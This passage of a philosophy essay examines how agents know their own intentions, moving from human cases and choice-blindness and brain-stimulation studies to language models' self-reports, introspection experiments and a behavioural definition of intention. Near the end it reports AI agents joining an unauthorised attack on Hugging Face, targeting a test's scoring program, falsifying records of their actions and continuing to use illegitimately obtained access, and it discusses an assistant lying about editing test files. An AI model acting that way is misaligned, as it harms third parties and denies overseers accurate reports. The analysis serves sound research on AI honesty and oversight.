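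According to Brunero, a defence like Setiya's has to establish that a false belief about one's own intention is irrational in this context, independently of means-ends coherence. One could try to establish this by appealing to Anna's evidence. She inferred that she intended to buy a ticket from her belief that she would be in Lisbon. But she has good grounds for expecting to be there only if she is likely to get a ticket, so she cannot use that expectation to show that she will try to get one. This is a fair criticism of her reasoning in the original case, but it does not apply when her evidence is a decision that failed to produce the intention. Her belief is then well supported, though false.

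### Excusing the mistaken agent

Wallace has a further reply if some intentions are not accessible. He considers someone who unconsciously intends to avenge an imagined childhood slight. This person would not seem irrational if he neglected the means to his revenge, so Wallace suggests that means-ends coherence does not apply to him. Wallace also doubts that a state so cut off from awareness could be an intention.

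The case of the woman who is settled on leaving her firm makes this less convincing. Suppose her contract requires three months' notice, and she knows that anyone who wants to be gone by July has to intend to resign by the end of March. She has turned down the autumn bid because she will be gone, but March passes and she does nothing about resigning. Her plans don't fit together, even though she would sincerely deny having them. Wallace could call her attitude a desire, but it settles what she turns down, as an intention does.

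Brunero thinks that the cognitivist's best option is to say that Anna is not irrational if she falsely believes that she intends to buy a ticket. He compares her to someone who doesn't know what her end requires, and whom nobody would call irrational for failing to do it. He also mentions a person who intends to buy a house next year and trusts that she will intend to fill in the paperwork when the time comes. If this belief can excuse her even when it is false, perhaps a false belief about one's present intentions can also be an excuse.

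The comparisons are not close. Someone who doesn't know what her end requires lacks the belief BEL(q → INTEND t), so she never satisfied the conditions of the rule. The person buying a house doesn't need the intention yet. Anna has the end and the belief about the means, and she needs the intention tonight. To excuse her, the cognitivist has to replace the rule with a weaker one:

(INTEND q ∧ BEL(q → INTEND t)) → ¬BEL(¬INTEND t)

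This follows from axiom K and Singh's principle without any axiom of introspection, so false beliefs no longer undermine the derivation. But the new rule prohibits Anna only from *believing* that she lacks the intention, and does not require her to have it.

Brunero rejects cognitivism for a reason that would hold even if people were never wrong about their intentions. Suppose Anna correctly believes that she doesn't intend to buy a ticket, and realises that she therefore won't reach Lisbon. When beliefs conflict, a rational person keeps those with the best evidence. Anna has strong introspective evidence that she lacks the intention and none that she has it, so by the rules of belief she should conclude that she isn't going to Lisbon. Yet she could just as reasonably decide to buy a ticket, and she should if the job is worth having. The cognitivist derivation may be right about which combinations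 of attitudes are irrational without explaining why they are.

### Making the intention a belief

Ratoff defends a more radical view, on which an intention simply is a belief about what one will do. Practical reasoning is then a kind of prediction. Anna has a lifetime of evidence about which ends she pursues, and she predicts from it that she will be in Lisbon on Friday. This prediction is her intention to be there. She then asks what is most likely to bring this about, and her conclusion that she will buy a ticket is her intention to buy one.

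On this view, Anna's suspicious inference in Bratman's example is close to the normal way of forming an intention. She only has to conclude "I will buy a ticket" instead of "I intend to buy a ticket". In KD45 even that difference disappears, because believing something is equivalent to believing that one believes it. Step 5 of the derivation then follows from step 4.

Not every prediction of one's own conduct is an intention. Ratoff's example is someone who knows from experience that he will offend his host at a party, but whose knowledge gives him no reason to do so. Ratoff therefore counts as intentions only beliefs about what one will do as an end or as a means to an end. This does not reopen the gap, since the equivalence holds whatever the belief is about. The gap would reopen if intentions also needed a particular causal history, since an agent can know what it believes but be wrong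 about how it came to believe it.

The identification therefore assumes that people are right about what they believe, rather than about what they intend, and this is also an idealisation. The smoker may believe that he expects to quit, although he has ordered next month's cigarettes and would never bet on his success. If people can be wrong about what they expect, Bratman's example has a counterpart in which Anna believes that she expects to buy a ticket but does not expect to buy one.

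There is also some reason to think that intentions are not beliefs. In *The Will*, Carruthers argues that cognitive science uses a notion of intention, often called "prospective memory", that does not reduce to other states. When a student recalls the intention to study for a test, it directs his attention towards things connected with studying, starts a search of his memory for the textbook, and suppresses competing plans such as playing a video game. Ratoff could answer that certain beliefs have these effects, but he would then need to explain why the effects are absent when somebody else, or the student in a gloomy moment, predicts the same action.

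### How people know what they intend

How often Bratman's case arises depends on how people form beliefs about their intentions. On Sarah Paul's account, they normally know what they intend because they have decided it. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout on her account, a decision is better grounds for such a belief than a wish because people regard a decision as making them answerable to demands of consistency, stability and means-ends coherence. Since decisions can fail to produce intentions, the account supports accuracy only as a rule with exceptions. It gives less support to positive introspection, since a person can come to have a plan without deciding on it, as the woman at the firm did. It doesn't support negative introspection either, because someone who remembers no decision may have forgotten it.

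According to the transparency account, Anna answers "Do I intend to buy a ticket?" by asking herself "Shall I buy a ticket?" She thinks about the job, the fare and the remaining seats, not about her state of mind. If she concludes that she will buy one, she has thereby decided to, which makes her answer true. This account supports accuracy more strongly than the previous one does, at least for answers reached in this way. It would also close Bratman's gap for anyone who followed the procedure, because they could not come to believe that they intended to do something without deciding to do it.

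But Anna need not follow it. In Bratman's example she works out what she must intend from her other beliefs, as a biographer might. Even if she does follow it, her sister's question may make her think about the fare and decide, so that her "yes" is true of what she intends now but may be false of what she intended a minute earlier. Transparency also gives positive introspection only limited support, because an intention that nobody asks about can go unnoticed.

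A third possibility is that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others, from what they say and do and the situation they are in. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls each of us an "inveterate auto-psychologist", and Carruthers defends a related view. On this account, it is normal for Anna to work out what she must intend, and for the woman to conclude that she intends to stay because she has gone a year without deciding to leave. People who interpret themselves this way can believe they have intentions they lack and miss intentions they have, so the account supports none of the three axioms. The account also predicts, as Carruthers suggested in 2009, that an experimenter could get people to attribute to themselves mental states they don't have by tampering with the cues they rely on.

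### Choice blindness

Lars Hall and Petter Johansson's laboratory in Lund has done this with a technique from card magic. In the original 2005 experiment, which Hall, Johansson and de Léon (2013) describe in *Recomposing the Will*, the experimenter held up photographs of two women and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. He then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials he secretly substituted a photograph of the other woman, which he had hidden behind the chosen one.

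Most participants failed to notice the switches. The chapter states that they detected "less than 75 percent" of them, but this is probably the share they missed, because the chapter then reports that the great majority "again" went undetected in a later experiment. Many participants explained their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had. One said that she liked the earrings, although the woman she had chosen wore none. When the experimenters revealed the trick, participants often showed surprise and sometimes disbelief.

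Hall and colleagues have since repeated the result with other faces, with abstract patterns and on a computer screen. In a supermarket, shoppers chose between two jams or two teas and then again tasted or smelled what they thought was the one they had chosen. They noticed fewer than half of the switches, even when the alternatives were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

The psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that such choices matter little, and asked whether the effect extends to decisions people think about carefully. In response, the Lund group gave people a two-page survey of moral opinions. When participants turned the page, a lightly glued slip came off the first page, revealing statements with the opposite meaning next to their original ratings. Someone who had agreed that Israel's violence in a conflict with Hamas was morally reprehensible now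 appeared to have agreed that it was acceptable. When asked to read some answers aloud and explain them, participants noticed only half of the reversals for current issues like this one, and fewer for abstract principles.

These experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons for a choice they did not make. Hall and colleagues found few differences between what participants said about real choices and about switched ones, and suggest that ordinary explanations may be confabulated too. But a true memory and a plausible reconstruction can sound alike, so similar wording does not show that the two kinds of explanation have the same origin. Participants also had good reason to trust the photograph or form in their hands. Someone who holds that people know their minds by deciding would also expect participants who had forgotten their choice to rely on this evidence.

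The result concerns intention only indirectly. Judging one face more attractive, or agreeing with a moral statement, does not commit anyone to a plan, and the false beliefs were mostly about what the participants had chosen or thought a moment before. A closer test would let Anna tick "I will buy my own ticket" or "I will wait for the firm to send one", switch the form, ask her what she intends to do, and then check whether she buys a ticket. If she ticked the second option, defended the switched answer, and then bought a ticket because she had been persuaded, the trick would have changed her intention instead of producing a false belief about it.

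### Stimulating the brain

A study of brain surgery comes closer to intentions to act. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, applied electrical currents to the brains of seven patients who were awake during an operation. The effects depended on the region and on the strength of the current, as Desmurget and colleagues summarise:

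| Region | What patients reported | What their bodies did |
|---|---|---|
| Right inferior parietal cortex | A strong intention and desire to move the opposite hand, arm or foot | No movement reported |
| Left inferior parietal cortex | An intention to move the lips and to talk | No movement reported |
| Parietal cortex, stronger current | That they had made the movement | No muscle activity |
| Premotor cortex | That they had not moved | Movements of the mouth and the opposite limbs |

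The Discover magazine report *found a part of the brain that makes you want to move* quotes two of the patients. When a researcher asked a 76-year-old man whether he had moved, he said no, he had felt a desire to roll his tongue in his mouth. After a stronger current, a 42-year-old man exclaimed that his hand had moved. According to Michel Desmurget, the stronger current activated areas that simulate how a movement will unfold. Feedback normally shows whether the movement has taken place, but here the parietal cortex was working in isolation.

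The patients' reports under the weaker parietal stimulation fit two descriptions equally well. The current may have produced a belief about an intention without the intention, or it may have produced a real intention that the patient then noticed. The study provides no way to tell which happened, because the patient's report is its only evidence of the intention. *Free will debates*, a critical article from 2010, raises a related objection that nobody tested whether patients can distinguish a feeling of intent caused by stimulation from an intention of their own. Even if they could not, that would not settle whether the stimulated state was an intention.

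A sudden desire to roll one's tongue is also not an intention of the kind Bratman describes. The patient had not made it part of a plan, and the study did not examine whether he would have kept to it or looked for ways to carry it out. The clear errors in the experiment were about movement. With the stronger current, patients believed they had moved when they had not. With premotor stimulation, they moved but denied it. This denial is not evidence of an unnoticed intention, because a movement that a surgeon causes may not come from any intention.

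In a later study, *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, magnetic pulses applied from outside the skull over the posterior parietal cortex produced no sensation of movement. The paper does not present this as a failed replication. Only four of Desmurget's patients had received parietal stimulation. Three of them were stimulated at points further to the side of the brain, and the fourth had a tumour near the stimulated point that might have altered how the area worked. The magnetic pulses also lasted half a second instead of four seconds, and the researchers asked about a sensation of movement, not an intention to move.

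Another study of awake patients, *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, supports the link between the premotor cortex and awareness of movement. Surgeons briefly stimulated either the premotor cortex or the primary somatosensory cortex while patients performed a hand movement. The patients reported on the movement either as they performed it or afterwards. Stimulating either area stopped the hand, but patients were unaware that it had stopped only when the premotor cortex was stimulated. They wrongly thought they were still performing the task they had set out to perform, so they were mistaken about whether they were carrying out their intention.

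Like the parietal cortex, the supplementary motor area in the frontal part of the brain can produce an urge to move. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* describes earlier experiments by Itzhak Fried and colleagues in which a weak current there gave patients an urge to move a particular part of the body, and a stronger current at the same point made the muscles contract. Haggard, whom the British Psychological Society quotes on the 2009 study, said the next question was how the frontal and parietal experiences differ.

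## Judging what a language model intends from what it says about itself

A language model is a program that has learned to continue text, and it readily answers questions about its own intentions. Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant built on such a model whether it will leave the test files alone, and it replies, "Yes, I intend to leave them unchanged." The developer can't look up the intention, as the cleaning robot's programmer could, because the model has no separate store of intentions. The reply's fluency is also weak evidence that the model has the intention. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models' training data include demonstrations of introspection, so a model can sound introspective whether or not its statements depend on anything inside it.

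### Eight combinations

Let φ be the state of affairs in which the test files stay unchanged. The assistant may or may not intend φ, may or may not believe that it does, and may or may not say that it does. For simplicity, assume that it believes either that it intends φ or that it doesn't intend φ. A statement is sincere if the speaker believes it, and a lie if the speaker believes it is false.

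| Intends φ? | Believes that it intends φ? | Says | Status of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "I intend φ." | Honest and true |
| Yes | Yes | "I don't intend φ." | Lie |
| Yes | No | "I intend φ." | Lie, but accidentally true |
| Yes | No | "I don't intend φ." | Honest error (unnoticed intention) |
| No | Yes | "I intend φ." | Honest error (false self-ascription) |
| No | Yes | "I don't intend φ." | Lie, but accidentally true |
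| No | No | "I intend φ." | Lie |
| No | No | "I don't intend φ." | Honest and true |

A lie can be accidentally true because the speaker may be wrong about its own intention. If the assistant intends to leave the tests alone, wrongly believes that it doesn't, and tells the developer that it does to reassure them, it tells the truth while trying to deceive. The traditional definition of lying also requires an intention to deceive, as Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) mention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. On that definition, anyone who accuses the assistant of lying about its plans for the tests must also show that it intended to deceive.

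The developer sees only the assistant's statement about its intention. That statement could be sincere or insincere, and true or false. Knowing only whether it is sincere, or only whether the assistant has the intention, still leaves two of the four combinations possible. In a logic such as FIPA's, where an agent intends something exactly when it believes that it does, honest errors and accidentally true lies are impossible.

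A language model may also fit none of the cases in the table. It may produce "I intend to leave them unchanged" without any belief about its intention, much as an actor speaks a line. The statement is then neither honest nor a lie, though it can still be true or false.

### What an answer proves

When a speaker sincerely says it intends to do something, we can infer that it does only if it is accurate about its own intentions, as with the smoker and his doctor. The choice-blindness experiments give some reason to doubt that people are always accurate about their own choices, and a model that learned to talk about itself from people's texts has no obvious advantage over them.

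A sincere denial doesn't rule out the intention either, since the assistant may have one it hasn't noticed, as the woman at the firm did. Lindsey suggests that if models become better at introspection, researchers may need to build "lie detectors" to check what models report about themselves. A device that detected only insincerity would miss both kinds of honest error and would flag some true statements.

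Suppose the assistant says that it intends to leave the test files unchanged and then edits one. The developer may conclude that it was deceiving him, but that conclusion depends on two inferences. First, he has to infer from the edit that the assistant didn't have the intention when it spoke, although it may have changed its plan since, edited the file by mistake, or lost its earlier statement from the text it was working with. Second, he has to infer from the missing intention that the assistant lied, although an assistant that mistakenly believed it had the intention would make the same statement and the same edit. To establish deceit, he needs evidence that the assistant believed something other than what it said.

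### A word the model did not choose

With a language model, researchers can alter the internal state and then ask about it. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, used this to test whether a model can distinguish a word it was going to say from one that someone put in its mouth. Users can write part of a Claude model's reply themselves, a practice known as prefilling. The experiment runs as follows:

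1. The model reads a sentence, and the prompt asks for the word that comes to mind.
2. The experimenter fills in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply.
3. The next message asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

Models typically call the word an accident, which is correct. Lindsey then repeated the test with altered activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. To find a pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model replied to a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average for other words. He added this pattern to the activations for the original sentence, before the forced reply. The model was then less likely to call the word an accident. In one example it claimed that it had meant to say "bread", made up an explanation, and then backed down because the explanation was so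 odd.

Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words and had another Claude model judge whether each answer disowned the word. As controls, he added the pattern for an unrelated word, to check that disturbance alone did not explain the changed answers, and he added the matching pattern only after the forced reply, which had no similar effect. He also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it. Of the nine publicly released Claude models in the study, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 changed their answers most, though many of the others changed theirs to some degree.

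A related experiment indicates how unreliable such self-reports are. Lindsey told the models that he might inject a thought and asked whether they noticed one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so a positive answer was good evidence, but a negative one was not. After an injection of "ocean", one model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Like the woman at the firm, the model denied having a state that visibly affected what it did.

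When the model accepts "bread" as its own, we can describe what happened in two ways. The model may never have intended to say "bread", in which case it falsely ascribes an intention to itself. Or the injection may have given it that intention, in which case it is right that it intended to say "bread" and wrong only about why the word appeared. The same difficulty arises with the patients who reported an urge to move under electrical stimulation.

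One can let a model reply freely and see which word it produces. Lindsey did something close to this when he injected a word during a sentence and asked the model which word it was thinking about. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best about two thirds of the way through the layers. Injection could also make the model accept a forced word, but that effect peaked just past the halfway point and was absent at the depth that worked best for naming the word. This is some evidence against the idea that injection simply creates an intention to say the word, since both effects should then occur at the same depth. The evidence isn't decisive, because the prompts differed and the score for naming the word also depended on copying the sentence correctly.

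In either case, the "intention" is modest. Lindsey applies the word to the model's earlier predictions of what comes next, because the program draws the assistant's words from them. This state can end after one word. It need not resist reconsideration or require the model to work out how to carry it out, so it lacks most of what Bratman expects of an intention. A model could pass this test every time and still be wrong about whether it will leave the test files alone.

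### Replications and criticism

Lindsey acknowledges that he used only one or a few prompts for each experiment, that models never encounter injections in training, and that a pattern meant to represent "bread" may carry other meanings for the model. He also acknowledges that he did not show directly that a model represents its own state *as* its own.

Outsiders have no access to the activations of the same models, so they have repeated the experiments on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, lists several replications of the experiment with injected thoughts. Vogel found that an open Qwen model could also detect injections. Rivera and Africa gave a model a small amount of extra training, after which it detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts it had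 not met in that training, with no false alarms. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also reports that models can detect earlier injections.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make the main criticism in *Can LLMs Introspect?* In Lindsey's trials, the activations were unusual exactly when someone had tampered with them, so a model that could tell only that something was odd would score as well as one that recognised the tampering. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt's wording pushed the model towards a concept and nobody tampered with its activations. Four open-weight models often reported tampering in these trials too, even though they had been told to distinguish the two.

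This explanation doesn't directly apply to the forced word. If the model were only registering that something was odd, a pattern for an unrelated word should work as well as the pattern for "bread", and Lindsey included that control to rule this out. But Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent its state as a state, and a good score can't show that it does. Their example is a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold. The rule could be highly reliable without monitoring anything as its own state. Likewise, a model could compare the forced word with its earlier prediction and answer "accident" if they differ. Lindsey proposes a mechanism roughly like this.

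How much this matters depends on what one expects of self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues criticize the claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own states. They say it is easier to achieve self-knowledge by inference, applying to oneself the methods one uses on others. If Carruthers is right that people know their own minds this way, a model could lack the dedicated capacity and still resemble us. Neither kind of self-knowledge would guarantee accuracy.

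### Describing a tendency

Other experiments concern what a model usually does, rather than what it was about to do at one moment. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in a particular way without training them to describe the behaviour. In Lindsey's summary, a model trained to make risky choices described its predisposition between two lotteries as "Risk-seeking". In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments with open-weight models. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, in either one layer or all layers, and measured how often the models' answers described the trained behaviour.

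| Trained behaviour | Typical question | Adapter in one layer | Adapters in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring a gamble to a smaller but certain reward | Which do you prefer, risk or safety? | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 85% | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" without saying it first | What word do you want the user to say? | 66% | 72% |
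| The same with "spring" | The same | 56% | 68% |

Bozoukov and colleagues then replaced the adapter with one fixed pattern added to the activations, which produced similar rates. Lindsey thinks that an earlier experiment of the same kind points, at least in part, to an introspective mechanism. A simpler explanation is that a pattern favouring anything to do with risk could make a model both choose the gamble and answer "risk" when a question offers "risk" and "safety". The answer would then be another effect of the tendency, and would not depend on a belief about the tendency. The word game does not rule this out, because a pattern for "ring" could also lead a model to define a ring when asked to define the word. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the patterns for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and they suggest that models may be adopting "self-aware personas" that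 depend on context.

Even if these answers express true beliefs, the beliefs are about tendencies, not intentions. A man may know that he interrupts people, yet never intend to, and he may even go into a meeting firmly intending not to. A careless programmer writes insecure code without meaning to make it insecure. So if a model says that its code is insecure, an observer has learned something about the code but nothing yet about what the model intends. Anyone who treats the answer as a confession of sabotage is attributing to the model an intention it has not avowed.

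The word game looks much more like carrying out a plan, because the model has to steer the conversation over several turns, choose its means, and avoid saying the word. But the researchers can also ask the model, when no game is under way, which word it wants the user to say. The answer "ring" is then at best a correct description of the aim it would adopt in a game, just as someone who always orders fish can truthfully say so when he has no plans to eat out.

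### A definition that needs no self-report

Ward and colleagues define intention by comparing the agent's action with an alternative, without reference to what the agent says or believes about itself. The agent intended an outcome if the alternative would have been at least as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed. If the agent has no reason left to act once it is sure to get the outcome anyway, the outcome was its reason for acting.

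In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to Bob, the fire costs him 30, and he doesn't care about the car.

| Certain even without the fire | Value of lighting the fire | Value of not lighting it | Does Bob still light it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 0 | Yes |
| The insurance payment | 70 | 100 | No |
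| The destruction of Alice's car | 70 | 0 | Yes |

Bob intended to get the payment, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew the fire would destroy it.

An agent may act for several reasons, none of which would be enough on its own. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, to look good to her friends and to get the tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 6 to her and the gift costs her 10, so giving is worth 18 − 10 = 8. If she were certain to get one benefit anyway, keeping the money would be worth only 6, and she would still give. If she were certain to get two, keeping the money would be worth 12, and she would keep it. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that would change her decision if they were all certain anyway, and from which none could be left out. Any two of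 the benefits form such a set, so Alice intends all three. She also receives the charity's newsletter, but it is worth nothing to her and belongs to none of these sets, so she does not intend to receive it.

The definition also applies to systems that produce no statements about themselves. For example, a recommender system receives a reward of 1 if the user watches and 0 if not. The user prefers comedy or drama with equal probability, and watches anything that matches this preference or is addictive. Always showing addictive material earns 1, while always showing comedy earns 0.5 on average. If the user were certain to watch whatever was shown, showing comedy would also earn 1, so the system shows addictive material in order to make the user watch.

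This result depends on which alternative the system's choice is compared with. The system could also earn 1 by matching the user's taste. Showing addictive material has no advantage over that policy to begin with, so the wish for viewers cannot explain why the system prefers it. The definition requires only that the outcome explain the choice over *some* available alternative, and an observer has to decide which alternatives to count.

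An agent's beliefs about the world do matter. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill his uncle by running him over, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. But the definition doesn't depend on what Louis believes about his own intentions, so an agent can intend something without noticing it, or believe he intends something when he doesn't. The definition covers only the purpose with which an agent acts, which Ward and colleagues distinguish from an intention for the future, such as the woman's intention to be gone by July.

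### Changing what is certain

An observer rarely knows how much an agent values an outcome. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version of the test, in which the observer makes an outcome certain and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy however the situation changes, and departs from its usual policy only when it gains by doing so.

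They apply this test to a program that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. A program trained with coins in many places did change course, which counts as evidence that it intended to get the coin.

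Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to get the user to say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. By the behavioural test, which does not require asking the model about its intentions, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend the user to say "apple".

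The test worked less well in another case, in which a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive, just as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or the sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

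The difficulty is general, because a prompt that makes an outcome certain also gives the model new information. When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that an ambulance was on its way to a user with a suspected heart attack, it stopped urging the user to call for help and recommended aspirin. They take this as evidence that it had intended the user to get help. That is plausible, but the news about the ambulance also changes what counts as good advice. Ward and colleagues left it to future work to extend their account to agents that make several decisions and to develop better empirical tests of intention.

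### Motives in reasoning text

In July 2026, investigators faced the problem on a much larger scale. During a test of their hacking abilities, about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evidence about their motives comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and the reasoning text they produced as they worked.

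To find out why agents joined, METR had other AI agents read 100 of the transcripts and label every motive that the text expressed. They found an interest in the program that scored the test in 97 of the transcripts, an interest in solutions or in records of other agents' work in 89, and an interest in helping other agents in 21. The main motive seemed to be the scoring program for around 60% of agents and solutions or records for roughly 30%, but METR considers these two motives often ambiguous.

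The labels describe what the reasoning text expressed, and an expressed motive may not be the one that led the agent to act. At least 86 of the 100 transcripts must have had both of the most common labels, since 97 + 89 − 100 = 86. The agents' behavior also doesn't show which motive led them to act, because agents with both took part in the same attack. The test proposed by Ward and colleagues, which would give the agents full information about the scoring program and check whether they still joined the attack, could help. But about 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that METR could not query and OpenAI had deactivated.

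Some agents gave more informative evidence by running experiments that could ruin their own chances on the test and whose results only other agents could use. An agent's aim of succeeding at its own task cannot explain why it would do this. In these cases the reasoning text often mentioned helping the others, so both the text and the conduct supported the conclusion that the agents intended to help.

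Reasoning text has one advantage over an answer to an investigator, because an agent may not expect anyone to read it. METR found that the agents were very interested in falsifying the record of their actions but did not seem interested in falsifying their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" This makes lies less likely in reasoning text, but an agent can still be honestly mistaken there about why it is doing something.

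METR also did not have time to inspect the labels carefully. It found that the AI agents doing the analysis made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they were being deceptive. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that the agents had falsified, though METR found only small and obvious tests of this kind.

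The transcripts also show how hard it is to decide whether an agent's conduct contradicts what it avowed. Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and some expressed ethical doubts, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent reasoned that it should refrain from interfering with running machines because of the ethical risks. It kept using access it had obtained illegitimately but, as far as METR knows, never deleted or restarted a machine. This conduct contradicts a resolution to leave the attack but is consistent with a resolution only to avoid that kind of damage, so an observer has to establish which one the agent avowed before accusing it of insincerity.

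### Whether there is anything to report

Some researchers would object to the whole table because they doubt that language models have beliefs or intentions. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's warning against applying words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" to these systems. They also mention researchers who studied lying in language models and defined it without reference to intent, because they thought intention had no clear definition for such models.

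The behavioural test is meant to meet this objection by giving "intends" a meaning that an observer can check. However, Ward and colleagues concede that their definition may ascribe intentions to any system that adapts when circumstances change. A thermostat switches the heating off when the room is warm for some other reason, so by the behavioural test it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues reply that ascribing intentions to a system is more appropriate the better one can model it as a rational agent, and they argue that GPT-4 approximately qualifies as one. They also admit that it is unclear how far their assumptions hold for language models.

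It can also be unclear whose intention a statement describes. A language model produces the words of a character, the assistant, and can produce those of other characters too. Lindsey leaves open how far a model ties its internal states to the assistant in particular. When the coding assistant says "I intend to leave them unchanged", the sentence might describe the character in this conversation or a disposition of the model that would appear in any conversation, and evidence for one reading need not support the other.

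Someone who accepts that a language model has behavioural intentions but denies that it has beliefs can still check whether its statements about its purposes are true. A developer who holds this view could ask an assistant why it is editing a file, use other means to guarantee the outcome it names, and see whether it stops editing. If it carries on, the developer has some evidence that its answer was false. But the developer could not call the answer a lie or an honest error, since both require the assistant to have a belief about its intention.
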